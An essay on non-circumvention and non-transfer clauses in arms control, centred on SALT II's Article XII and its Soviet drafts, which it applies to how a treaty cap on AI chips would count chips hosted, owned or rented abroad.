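# Non-circumvention clauses: from missile transfers to allies under SALT II to AI chips hosted abroad

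## National caps and the problem of allies outside the treaty

A non-circumvention clause is a treaty provision that forbids the parties to get around the treaty's limits by indirect means, without listing the forbidden acts. In arms control, such clauses mostly concern allies. Suppose two rivals agree to a national cap, a fixed limit on how many of some weapon each may hold, but their allies sign nothing. One rival could pass weapons to an ally. Both rivals' totals would stay within the cap, yet the other side would face more weapons than it expected when it agreed to the cap. Drafters can address this with a transfer ban, which forbids giving the limited weapons to other states, or with a vaguer promise not to circumvent the treaty.

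American and Soviet negotiators faced this choice in SALT II, the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ran from 1972 to 1979. Negotiators of any cap on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models, would face it again. Companies already rent such chips in data centres abroad, so a state outside the treaty (a third state) could hold or host many of the chips the treaty was meant to limit.

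### What SALT II limited, and for whom

In Article III of SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each government agreed to hold no more than 2,400 strategic weapons. The limit covered launchers of intercontinental missiles (those with a range above 5,500 kilometres), launchers of submarine missiles, heavy bombers such as the American B-52, and ballistic missiles fired from aircraft. It would fall to 2,250 from 1 January 1981, and each side had until the end of that year to finish dismantling or destroying the excess. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons within the total.

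Article V set smaller ceilings inside that total, mainly for MIRVs: several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target. Each side could have at most 820 land-based launchers for MIRVed missiles. Those launchers, together with submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles and MIRVed missiles fired from aircraft, could not exceed 1,200. Heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres came on top, and the whole group could not exceed 1,320. (One reprint, *SALT II Text* (1979), gives that last figure as 1,320,455, which is a misprint.)

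For missiles based on land or at sea, the parties counted silos and submarine tubes, not the missiles themselves. They had agreed to check on each other with satellites and other national means, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so they counted by type. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the talks, once either side had tested a missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and once a launcher had contained or fired such a missile, every launcher of its type counted toward the 1,320 limit. Weapons in storage or under repair counted too. Under Article VI, a weapon stayed in the total until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it or removed it by a procedure that the two sides had yet to agree on. The article contains no procedure for a weapon that one side gives to another government.

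The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. British and French missiles counted towards neither side's total, and both countries could expand their nuclear forces without breaking any commitment. A 1986 survey of nuclear forces in the FAS archive records that France had begun to deploy MIRVed submarine missiles, the first state besides the two superpowers to do so, and that Britain was adding warheads, missiles and aircraft.

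Early in the talks, the Soviet side had proposed counting American forward-based systems, the nuclear-capable forces that the United States kept within reach of Soviet territory, many of them in allied countries. The framework that President Ford and General Secretary Brezhnev settled at Vladivostok in November 1974 left these systems out. Its total of 2,400 covered intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. That left a one-sentence promise in Article XII not to circumvent the treaty through other states.

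### A treaty that never entered into force

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate. The Senate never voted to ratify, and the Soviet Union did not ratify either. As signatories, both countries had a general duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which lasts until a state makes clear that it will not join. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, the United States announced in 1981 that it would not ratify, and after that the limits were only political promises.

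Carter declared in 1980 that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, recalled pledging in 1982 not to undercut the unratified agreement while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. These promises had some effect on what the United States kept in service. As new cruise-missile bombers were completed, the government dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines to stay under the treaty's limit of 1,320, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

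American observance ended in two steps in 1986. On 27 May (FAS gives the 26th, but Reagan's published statement has the later date), Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions on strategic forces. On 28 November the Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service without retiring anything in exchange, which took the United States over the 1,320 limit. The *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, which presented this second step to Reagan, described it as "passing out of technical observance of SALT II". NTI's chronology wrongly lists the breach under 1985. Had the treaty entered into force, it would have expired on 31 December 1985, before either step.

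The end of Soviet compliance is harder to date. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), both states honoured the terms until 1986. According to NTI, however, the Soviet Union was under all the sub-limits but above the overall limit of 2,250 at the end of 1989, and in July 1990 it was still declaring that it kept within the limits. START I replaced SALT II in 1991.

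This history limits what anyone can learn from SALT II about circumvention. Under the treaty, the two governments could raise complaints in a joint commission, but nobody had the power to decide them. On 27 January 1984, the Soviet Union accused the United States of breaking the non-circumvention commitment by deploying Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles. The accusation rested on one government's reading of an unratified text, and no ruling followed.

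### What a cap on AI chips would count

A cap on chips would need a standard unit to count, as SALT II had with the launcher. Under SALT II, a silo for a heavy Soviet missile and a silo for a light American one each counted as one towards the limit of 2,400. Chips can't be counted this way because a new model can do several times the work of an older one. A limit on the number of chips would therefore reward whichever side replaced its stock faster.

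The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a standard one. Multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance, divide by the performance of the standard chip, and add up the results:

total = n₁ × (p₁ ÷ p₀) + n₂ × (p₂ ÷ p₀) + …

Here n is the number of chips of a type, p is the performance of one such chip, and p₀ is the performance of the standard chip. For example, a hypothetical country with 100,000 standard chips, 40,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as powerful, and 50,000 old chips that are 0.4 times as powerful would have the equivalent of 220,000 standard chips (100,000 + 100,000 + 20,000). AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* similarly defines a country's total computing power as its stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each, and puts the American lead over China at roughly ten to one. Analysts tend to use a well-known Nvidia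 model as the standard and count in "H100-equivalents" or "H200-equivalents".

Agreeing on what "performance" means is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical means for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, lists several measures in use. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and suits a limit on a single training run. FLOP per second measures speed and suits a limit on what a country holds, and total processing performance is another measure of a chip. None of these measures is neutral, because two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory, and the one with more memory is much more useful for some AI work. The parties would also have to list the types of chip that count. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only AI accelerators, the chips built for AI work, and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

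### Host, owner or user

The parties need a unit, which sets how much each chip counts, and a counting rule, which decides whose total it goes into. A missile silo in Montana clearly counted toward the American total, because the United States owned it, commanded it and had it on its own soil. Chips can be owned by a company from one country, used by a company from another and located in a third. For example, a Chinese company might rent an American company's chips in a Malaysian data centre by remote access, that is, over a network from another country.

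Under a host rule, a state's total includes every chip on its territory, whoever owns it. The chips in the example are hosted in Malaysia, so they count toward its total, which a treaty between the United States and China does not cap.

Under an owner rule, a state's total includes every chip its government and companies own, wherever the chips are. The same chips now count towards the American total, even though a Chinese company uses them.

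Under a user rule, a state's total includes all the chips that its government and companies compute on, including rented ones. The rented chips therefore count towards China's total for as long as the rental lasts.

So the same building can count toward the American total, the Chinese total or neither, and a treaty that set only a numerical cap would let each party choose the interpretation that suited it.

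### Where proposals stood in December 2026

No treaty cap on AI chips is in force, and no government appears to have proposed one. Governments have adopted or discussed other kinds of numerical limits.

American export policy comes nearest in form to a national cap. Under a rule of January 2026, the United States allows a limited quantity of advanced chips to go to China, in proportion to sales to American customers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s counting only the two main models affected, and up to 2.3 million if the government allowed every chip that the rule newly makes eligible (CNAS, 2026). *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that in March officials were also considering a limit for each Chinese company, with comparable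 chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, counting towards it. Treaty drafters could borrow the arithmetic, but Washington sets these limits and can change them on its own. They also apply to what China buys from American firms, while a national cap would limit what each country holds, including the United States.

In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would pause the development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place. The bill was still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It also calls for international agreements to keep superintelligence from being built elsewhere, Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

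The most detailed published treaty design that covers chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The outline of the agreement restricts what people do with chips and where they may gather them, but it sets no national cap on the number of chips under monitoring.

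Scher and colleagues also want every country inside the agreement, which the SALT II negotiators did not attempt, with benefits for those that join and sanctions where persuasion fails. They think that without global enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would be undone by the next closest developer, probably within a couple of years. Universal membership would mostly remove the problem of allies outside the treaty, but they concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A narrower bargain between the two leading powers would bring the problem back.

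The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not on limiting chips. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits, and that a separate channel will carry warnings of incidents. In November, before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and the incident channel. His list, as Mint gives it in *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, does not include limits on chips.

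The Shenzhen meeting did not change this. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. VOA also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that his administration was not about to offer a cap on its own chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

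## The Soviet demand for a ban on transfers

A transfer ban has four parts: the items it covers, the acts it forbids, the recipients it applies to, and how far it extends to help short of delivery, such as parts, drawings or training. A gap in any of them leaves a way around the ban. For example, a government can lend a weapon if the ban mentions only sales, or send blueprints for its ally to build from if it mentions only finished missiles.

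Soviet negotiators proposed that SALT II include a ban on transfers. The two delegations worked from a joint draft text that used brackets to mark wording only one side wanted. The version of 13 November 1975 is attached to an American planning paper, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. In draft Article XIV, each party would undertake not to transfer strategic offensive arms to other states and not to assist in their development, "in particular" by transferring components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The whole article was a Soviet proposal, and the draft contains no American alternative.

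The ban was broad. The words "in particular" made components and drawings only examples, so training or the loan of a test range might also count. Draft Article XIV also covered all "strategic offensive arms", not just those the agreement limited, and the delegations had not settled which weapons it would limit. The Soviet side wanted to ban sea-based cruise missiles (small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead) with a range over 600 kilometres, and the American side did not. Even if the Americans had won that argument, Moscow could still have claimed that such missiles were strategic and that Washington must not give them to anyone.

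The Soviets also proposed draft Article XIII, a non-circumvention clause. Each party would promise to take no action that "could lead to" the agreement being weakened or circumvented through one or more third states, "or in any other manner". The words "could lead to" set a low threshold, since a government making a complaint would only have to show that an action might weaken or circumvent the agreement, not that anyone had done so or meant to. The words "or in any other manner" extend the clause beyond allies.

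Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, made Moscow's aim clear when he introduced the article in August 1975. He also asked the United States to declare that it would not build up its forward-based systems, which the Vladivostok framework had left out, and that it would take steps to reduce them. Stationing an American bomber in West Germany under American command involves no transfer, so draft Article XIV did not cover it, though draft Article XIII might have.

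### Earlier bans on warships and missile defences

One precedent for a transfer ban was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy capped the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers and agreed to scrap some existing ships. A country might prefer to sell a surplus battleship, as the United States had sold two to Greece in 1914. Under Article XVIII, no party could dispose of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" in such a way that it might join a foreign navy. A sale through a private broker would also break the rule if the ship might end up in a foreign navy. The parties' shipyards could still build new warships for governments outside the treaty, as long as the ships kept to the treaty's limits on size and guns.

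The closer model was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 to limit defences against missiles. In Article IX, each country agreed not to transfer ABM systems or their components to other states, and not to deploy them abroad. An agreed statement extended the ban to technical descriptions and blueprints drawn up specifically for building them. The Soviet drafts of 1975 borrowed from this text. Draft Article XIV repeated the reference to components, technical descriptions and blueprints, and draft Article XIII opened with the same purpose as Article IX, to ensure the "viability and effectiveness" of the agreement.

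| | Naval Treaty, Article XVIII (1922) | ABM Treaty, Article IX (1972) | Soviet draft Article XIV (1975) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Any warship | ABM systems and components that the treaty limits | Strategic offensive arms |
| Forbidden act | Gift, sale or any mode of transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Recipient | Any foreign navy | Other states | Other states |
| Help short of delivery | None mentioned | Technical descriptions and blueprints, under an agreed statement | Any help with development, with components, descriptions and blueprints as examples |

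American negotiators had expected the Soviet side to ask for the same thing again. On 18 April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty's signature, they put on record that Article IX set no precedent for offensive arms, whose transfer was "a far more complex issue, which may require a different solution". They did not say why it was more complex, but the main reason was probably the allies' position. No NATO ally had a missile defence or was about to buy one, so Article IX did not deprive them of anything. The treaty as a whole even suited Britain and France, whose small missile forces were more likely to reach their targets if Soviet defences stayed limited.

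Britain had already bought offensive arms, Polaris submarine missiles, from the United States under a 1963 agreement. It built its own submarines and warheads, but depended on American suppliers for the missiles and for much of the equipment and support that kept them working. Draft Article XIV would have stopped Britain from buying a successor to Polaris there. It is less clear whether Britain could still have bought spare parts for Polaris. The ban on assisting "development" suggests new weapons, but the article also mentioned components, so the Soviet government could have cited it to object to a shipment of parts.

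The ban would have applied to both countries, but the Soviet Union would have given up very little, since it had not had an ally with a strategic missile force to supply since withdrawing its advisers from China in 1960. The United States would have given up its main form of nuclear cooperation with Britain. Such a bargain would have struggled to meet the standard that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance later set. In testimony of November 1977, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he told senators that any agreement must leave the United States and its allies "at least as strong relative to the Soviet Union" as they would be without one.

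### The American plan to postpone the issue

The planning paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists "non-transfer and non-circumvention issues" as postponed and calls for deleting both Soviet draft articles. The paper is undated, but it amends the text of 13 November 1975 and comes from President Ford's White House files, so it must date from between that day and January 1977, when Ford left office.

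The deletion was part of a larger idea, under which the two governments would sign what they had agreed at Vladivostok and aim to settle the hardest questions in further talks by October 1977. In the meantime, the agreement would not limit the Soviet Backfire bomber or cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range. This combination was unattractive to the Soviet side because the United States would have been free to develop most kinds of cruise missile, and the agreement would not have stopped it from passing them to its allies.

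President Carter's administration brought two proposals to Moscow in March 1977, including a similar offer that would also have set the Backfire and cruise missiles aside. But by then the American position on allies had changed. According to the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), Vance said that SALT II itself would have to resolve non-circumvention and non-transfer, but did not say how.

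### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had just told Vance that his government attached "exceptional importance" to the matter. He asked for both obligations in words very close to the 1975 drafts, then said the United States must reduce its forward-based forces. He complained that American representatives met these points with "an indefinite smile", and wondered aloud whether the Soviet Union had settled for too little by leaving such questions out of the agreement.

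This reflected a disagreement about the purpose of the caps. The Americans saw SALT as a comparison of two states' strategic forces, so they considered equal totals fair. Gromyko looked at the weapons that could hit the Soviet Union. His list of factors affecting strategic stability included American aircraft on carriers near Soviet territory and the nuclear arms of America's NATO allies. On that view, a missile supplied to Britain mattered as much as one the United States kept.

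The United States answered that the same argument applied to Soviet missiles. Vance told Gromyko that if the Soviet side brought up forward-based forces, the United States would have to raise the medium- and intermediate-range missiles deployed in Europe. The Soviet Union was then replacing its older missiles of this class with the SS-20, which carried three warheads, could reach targets across Western Europe, and was the weapon American allies there feared most. Gromyko had said in the same meeting that he would "object categorically" to discussing the SS-20, even though his government wanted to control what the United States gave to those allies.

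The Soviet Union worried more about cruise missiles than about existing British forces, because nobody knew how many cruise missiles there would be or who would have them. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, dates clear signs of deep Soviet concern to early 1975 at the latest, some months before Semenov tabled draft Article XIII. Britain had four Polaris submarines with sixteen missiles each. Those 64 launchers were less than 3 per cent of the 2,400 that each superpower could hold, too few to explain the strength of the Soviet demand.

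Several features of the new American missile made a transfer hard to control. The submarine version was a little over six metres long and fitted in a torpedo tube. It had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests, and its designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. Huisken points out that nobody could reliably tell its range or type of warhead from its appearance, its test flights or what carried it. If Washington gave an ally what it called a short-range conventional missile, Soviet observers would have no good way to check. American officials also claimed a ten-year lead in the technology, and blueprints could have saved an ally much of that time. The reference to technical descriptions and blueprints in draft Article XIV therefore seems less like boilerplate from the ABM Treaty.

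It is less clear how much the Soviet leadership would have conceded to get a ban. In late September 1977 Gromyko told Carter that without a suitable solution on transfers and circumvention the agreement "would not be effective". But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records him placing these among the questions that "could be classified as secondary" and leaving them to the delegations in Geneva. The same evening he made concessions on missile launchers and asked for nothing on transfers in return. He may have been clearing the way for a deal, and he evidently did not mean to hold it up over this issue.

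### The alarm in NATO

The United States had started its cruise missile programme in 1972 without a clear idea of what the weapon was for, and at first its negotiators had some freedom to trade it away. American and allied officers then found uses for it in Europe, and according to Huisken, each new use reduced what the negotiators could concede. In autumn 1977 Manfred Wörner, who chaired the defence committee of the West German parliament, named cruise missiles among the technologies NATO should exploit to deter a conventional attack.

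By then the two sides were discussing a three-year protocol to the treaty that would ban the deployment of ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. At the NATO ministers' meeting of December 1977, European officials indicated that they feared the temporary ban would become permanent and that they would be unable to buy the missiles or the technology from the United States. On 7 December Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the ministers that the United States had made "no commitment not to transfer technology to its European allies". Vance added the next day that the protocol's limits would end when the protocol did. The episode is described in *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that was critical of the treaty.

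Brown's assurance was accurate, but the American government was already preparing a compromise. Early in October, the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* had instructed the delegation in Geneva to keep pressing for a general non-circumvention formula. If that failed, the head of the delegation could seek permission to add "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The addition came almost word for word from the end of the Soviet draft Article XIII. It took nothing from draft Article XIV, so it did not mention transfers, components or blueprints.

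Carter approved the instructions and wrote beside them that the non-transfer provision should "apply to any weapon limited or prevented in SALT II". He did not explain the note. Draft Article XIV had left open which items the clause covered. On its face, Carter's note would settle that question by tying the clause to weapons that the treaty itself capped or banned.

American officials planned to show the new fallback wording to their allies before Moscow. In a second memorandum of the same title, Brzezinski (1977) passed on guidance from a meeting of 22 November that the delegation was not to discuss the fallback with the Soviet side "in any manner" until the first round of four-power talks on it with Britain, France and West Germany was over. A note to a third memorandum, Brzezinski (1978), records a decision of 9 January to consult the NATO allies on it more widely. The order of these steps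 is good evidence that American officials thought the clause might harm the allies.

During 1978 the allies began to worry again, this time about a general promise not to circumvent the treaty. The promise would outlast the three-year protocol, and the Soviet Union could read it as amounting to a ban on transfers. *European Reactions to SALT II* reports, at second hand, that the Soviet reading covered cruise missiles and their technology in any form. The American government rejected that reading. In January 1979 the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany met Carter in Guadeloupe and publicly supported concluding the treaty quickly. The Heritage paper attributes this to domestic politics, deference to Washington and a belief that criticism would come too late. American assurances may also have eased their worries.

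The clause also raised doubts in the United States. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become one of the treaty's leading critics, wrote that same month that the non-circumvention provision "would appear to ban the significant transfer to third countries" of weapons the agreements limited. He thought it unclear how far the provision would also ban the transfer of components or technology.

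## What Article XII of SALT II forbids

Article XII, the clause that worried Nitze, is a single sentence in *SALT II Text*. To ensure the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", each party "undertakes not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

The two governments did not define "circumvent", though they settled smaller matters in agreed statements that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty. These statements set out how to measure a missile's launch-weight and define a "significant increase" in test launchers as 15 per cent or more, but none is attached to Article XII. The article's meaning therefore depends on its wording, its earlier drafts and what each side said about it.

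### From a test of effect to a test of conduct

The 1975 Soviet draft, held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has the same aim as Article XII and almost the same ending, but the negotiators changed the middle.

| | Soviet draft Article XIII (1975) | Article XII (1979) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | "viability and effectiveness" | "viability and effectiveness" |
| What a party promises | Not to take "actions which could lead to" a certain result | "not to circumvent" |
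| What must not happen to the provisions | "being weakened or circumvented" | Circumvention only |
| Route through allies | "through a third state or third states" | "through any other state or states" |
| Other routes | "or in any other manner" | "or in any other manner" |

Changing "a third state" to "any other state" made no practical difference to Britain or France, but removing "could lead to" made a large one. Under the Soviet draft, the test was an action's possible effects. If the United States had trained British crews to operate a new missile, for example, the training would have added nothing to either side's total, but it could have helped Britain field a larger force, which would have made the cap worth less to Moscow. That possibility might have been enough for a complaint under the Soviet draft.

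Under Article XII, a party breaches the treaty if its conduct circumvents one of the provisions. A Soviet complaint would have to name the provision, such as the limit of 2,250 in Article III, and show that the United States had achieved indirectly what that provision forbids. Training British crews would not count as circumvention, since no article stops the United States from training foreign submariners.

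Dropping "weakened" narrowed the clause further, because a party can weaken a treaty without evading it, for instance by helping an ally build weapons the treaty never covered.

Article XII leaves open whether a party must intend to evade the treaty. In ordinary English "circumvent" suggests a purpose, and a government accused under the article would no doubt say that its purpose was innocent. But Article XV, on verification, explicitly bans "deliberate concealment measures", and an agreed statement explains what makes a measure deliberate. Article XII contains no such word, so a Soviet lawyer could have argued that American motives were irrelevant.

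### How the two governments reached this wording

The sentence finally agreed for Article XII begins with American wording and ends with Soviet wording, as did the fallback that Washington prepared in autumn 1977. Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 3 November that virtually all the remaining issues had gone to the delegations in Geneva. Later that month Brzezinski wrote that the head of the American delegation would in due course be authorized to find out informally whether the fallback "might serve as an acceptable compromise".

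Washington meant to consult its allies first, so the Soviet side probably heard of the offer no earlier than the winter of 1977–78. The signed text uses the fallback wording, so Moscow must have accepted it between then and June 1979. Moscow obtained an explicit reference to other states but gave up "could lead to", "weakened" and all of draft Article XIV, which would have banned transfers. The vagueness of the remaining text probably made agreement easier, because each government could interpret it in its own way.

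Britain's Cabinet Secretary, John Hunt, saw the danger of such vagueness in 1977. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, an archival history of the American sale of Trident missiles to Britain, quotes his warning that any non-circumvention provision would probably give the Russians "a peg on which they can hang claims, however unjustified", that the United States was infringing the agreement. Even an unjustified claim could hurt Britain if Washington had to weigh each sale against the state of its talks with the Soviet Union.

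### The American reading

In March 1978 the White House decided to issue an interpretive statement at the signing of the treaty, saying that American cooperation with the allies would continue. According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, the White House wanted to keep the allies' support for SALT and to explain publicly what the clause meant for that cooperation. On 11 July 1979 Sir Ian Gilmour, who spoke for the British Foreign Office in the House of Commons, summarised Carter's public position, telling MPs that SALT II would not affect "existing patterns of co-operation and collaboration within the Alliance" and would not prevent cooperation in modernisation (Hansard, 1979).

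The promise about existing patterns protected supplies already under way, such as parts for Britain's Polaris missiles. The promise about modernisation mattered more to the British because it could cover a replacement for Polaris. Gilmour added that confidential American assurances had also satisfied the British government, but he gave no details.

Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, reportedly told senators that under the interpretive statement the United States could provide its allies with "modernised forces along the lines of the Cruise Missile and Trident submarines". *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* takes the remark second-hand from a study of the options for replacing Polaris by two British officials, Anthony Duff and Ronald Mason, and places it in a Senate meeting on ratification. But Duff and Mason's report was ready in December 1978, six months before the treaty was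 signed, so Brown may have been speaking at an earlier briefing.

An interpretive statement also carries less weight than the agreed statements in the treaty, because only one side makes it. If the Soviet Union had accepted that transfers to allies could continue, the two governments could have recorded this under Article XII, as they did with understandings on dozens of smaller points. Instead, the United States announced its reading alone. This told the Soviet Union how the United States would behave, and American lawyers could later have argued that the Soviet side signed knowing it, but it did not commit the Soviet government to the same view.

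The drafting history is the best support for the American reading, and Gilmour relied on it in the Commons. Winston Churchill, a Conservative MP and grandson of the wartime prime minister, had asked whether Articles XII and XIII would rule out another agreement like the 1962 Nassau agreement, in which President Kennedy promised Britain Polaris missiles. Article XIII forbids each party to take on international obligations that conflict with the treaty. A sales agreement would violate Article XIII only if the treaty already forbade the sale, so the answer depended on Article XII.

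Churchill then asked what the two articles did prevent, if they allowed the sale of strategic weapons to third countries. Gilmour replied that he was "confusing the non-circumvention clause with a no-transfer clause". He said the ABM Treaty contained a no-transfer clause, but the United States had successfully resisted Soviet demands for one in SALT II.

Gilmour was right about the history. The Soviet side had asked for a ban on transfers and knew how to write one, but signed a treaty without one. This did not answer Churchill's question, though, because a particular transfer might still be a circumvention even if the treaty does not ban transfers in general.

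### The Soviet reading

There is less evidence for the Soviet reading, and most of it comes from Western accounts. According to *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, Soviet negotiators argued throughout the talks that the United States could evade the treaty's qualitative restrictions (those on types of weapon) by secretly passing forbidden weapons or technology to its NATO allies. The two sides included the clause to ease this concern. If that is right, Article XII must cover at least some transfers, because otherwise it would not have addressed the Soviet concern.

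The Soviet government may have wanted much more than that. *European Reactions to SALT II* attributed to it a broad reading that treated any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology as circumvention. This is hearsay from a critic who had reason to stress the danger, but it is plausible, since Moscow had sought such a ban since 1975. If that reading were correct, the vague clause would have given the Soviet side the ban it had failed to obtain explicitly, at least for cruise missiles.

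An earlier Soviet statement fits poorly with such a broad reading. In August 1975, a week after submitting his draft of Article XIII, Semenov said that in the next round of negotiations his government would raise American forward-based systems and the existence of nuclear weapons in third countries. The American side refused to put either subject on the agenda. Semenov's statement suggests that he did not expect the agreement then under discussion to settle the question of allied forces. But it is weak evidence about transfers, because he was talking about existing weapons.

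The Soviet accusation of January 1984 concerned missiles that remained under American command. Moscow had used Hunt's peg, though not against a transfer.

### Whether selling a capped missile circumvents the cap

The argument against transfers is that a party circumvents a treaty's cap on a missile if it sells some of those missiles to an ally, because the other party then faces more of them than before. This argument depends on several claims that need separate answers.

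Article III limits the number of weapons each side has, not the number it faces. British and French missiles were outside both totals, so Moscow knew that it would face more weapons than the American total. A Soviet lawyer could point to the preamble, in which the parties accept "the principle of equality and equal security", and argue that equal security takes account of a rival's allies. But the preamble sets no limit, and the United States had consistently refused to count allied forces.

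The argument also assumes that a missile threatens the Soviet Union just as much in British hands as in American ones. The usual reply, that Britain alone would decide whether to fire it, is not very convincing on military grounds. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* points out that Britain had committed its force to NATO, and that its dependence on American missiles gave Washington some control over British nuclear policy. Britain's ability to decide for itself was even part of its value to the alliance, because it made the nuclear threat to Moscow more credible. Soviet planners therefore had good reason to count British missiles together with American ones, even though the treaty did not.

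It is harder to tell whether a transfer gives the supplier anything that the cap denies it. Suppose the United States had exactly 2,250 weapons and transferred a submarine with sixteen missile tubes to Britain. Article VI has no procedure for removing transferred weapons from the count, so, read literally, those tubes would still count toward the American total and the United States could not build sixteen more. The two allies together would have no more launchers than before.

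The result is different if a British shipyard builds the submarine and the United States sells only the missiles. The treaty counts a submarine's launch tubes rather than its missiles, so tubes built in Britain would not count toward the American total. The allies' combined force would grow by sixteen launchers while the American count stayed at 2,250. The Soviet complaint has some merit in this case, but the United States would still have no more launchers than the treaty allows and would not command any of the new ones.

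Churchill points out that the words "through any other state or states" must forbid something. They can forbid using an ally as a front without covering ordinary sales. For example, the United States might place launchers above its limit under a British flag while keeping command of them, or pay an ally to hold weapons for it until a crisis. The Soviet side had itself proposed a separate article on transfers, which suggests that it did not trust a non-circumvention clause to cover every transfer. But the separate article would also have covered drawings and other help, so the two drafts could have overlapped. The existence of both drafts shows only that some transfers might not be circumvention.

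The argument therefore fails as a general rule about sales. It is much stronger when the ally's weapons substitute for weapons that the seller could not add to its own force, and when the seller keeps real control over them. Article XII does not specify how much control would be too much.

### Whether the clause adds anything to good faith

One objection to Article XII is that it is redundant. States must already perform their treaties in good faith, and a state that evades a limit through an ally is plainly not doing so. On this view, Article XII does not affect whether a sale to Britain is lawful. The treaty has at least one other provision of this kind, Article XIII, which mostly forbids the parties from making commitments to others that would break the treaty.

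The objection is largely right as a matter of law, since it is hard to think of an act that would break Article XII and still count as good-faith performance. But the article's reference to other states removes one possible defence, that a party's dealings with countries outside the treaty do not concern the other party.

The clause had a greater effect on politics. A government can complain more easily under a numbered article than under a general principle, and the joint commission existed partly to consider such complaints. Hunt had feared this. American officials also seem to have expected the clause to have consequences, since they planned a public statement to explain it.

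Article XII never took legal effect, because SALT II never entered into force. The signatories had only the interim duty, described in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A breach of that duty is harder to establish than a breach of Article XII would have been, and far harder than a breach of the Soviet draft. Replacing the missiles on a British force of 64 launchers might have made a ceiling of 2,250 somewhat less valuable to Moscow, but it would hardly have defeated the treaty's purpose.

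### A banned type and a set of blueprints

A charge of circumvention is strongest when the treaty bans the seller itself from having the weapon. Article IX forbids each party to develop, test or deploy several types of weapon, including ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres for use on surface ships. If the United States designed such a missile for the British navy, it would break Article IX directly, and Article XII would not be needed. If it instead paid British engineers to design the missile and lent them its own staff, it could argue that Britain had developed it. That defence would fail under Article XII, because the United States would be doing through another state what it had promised not to do itself.

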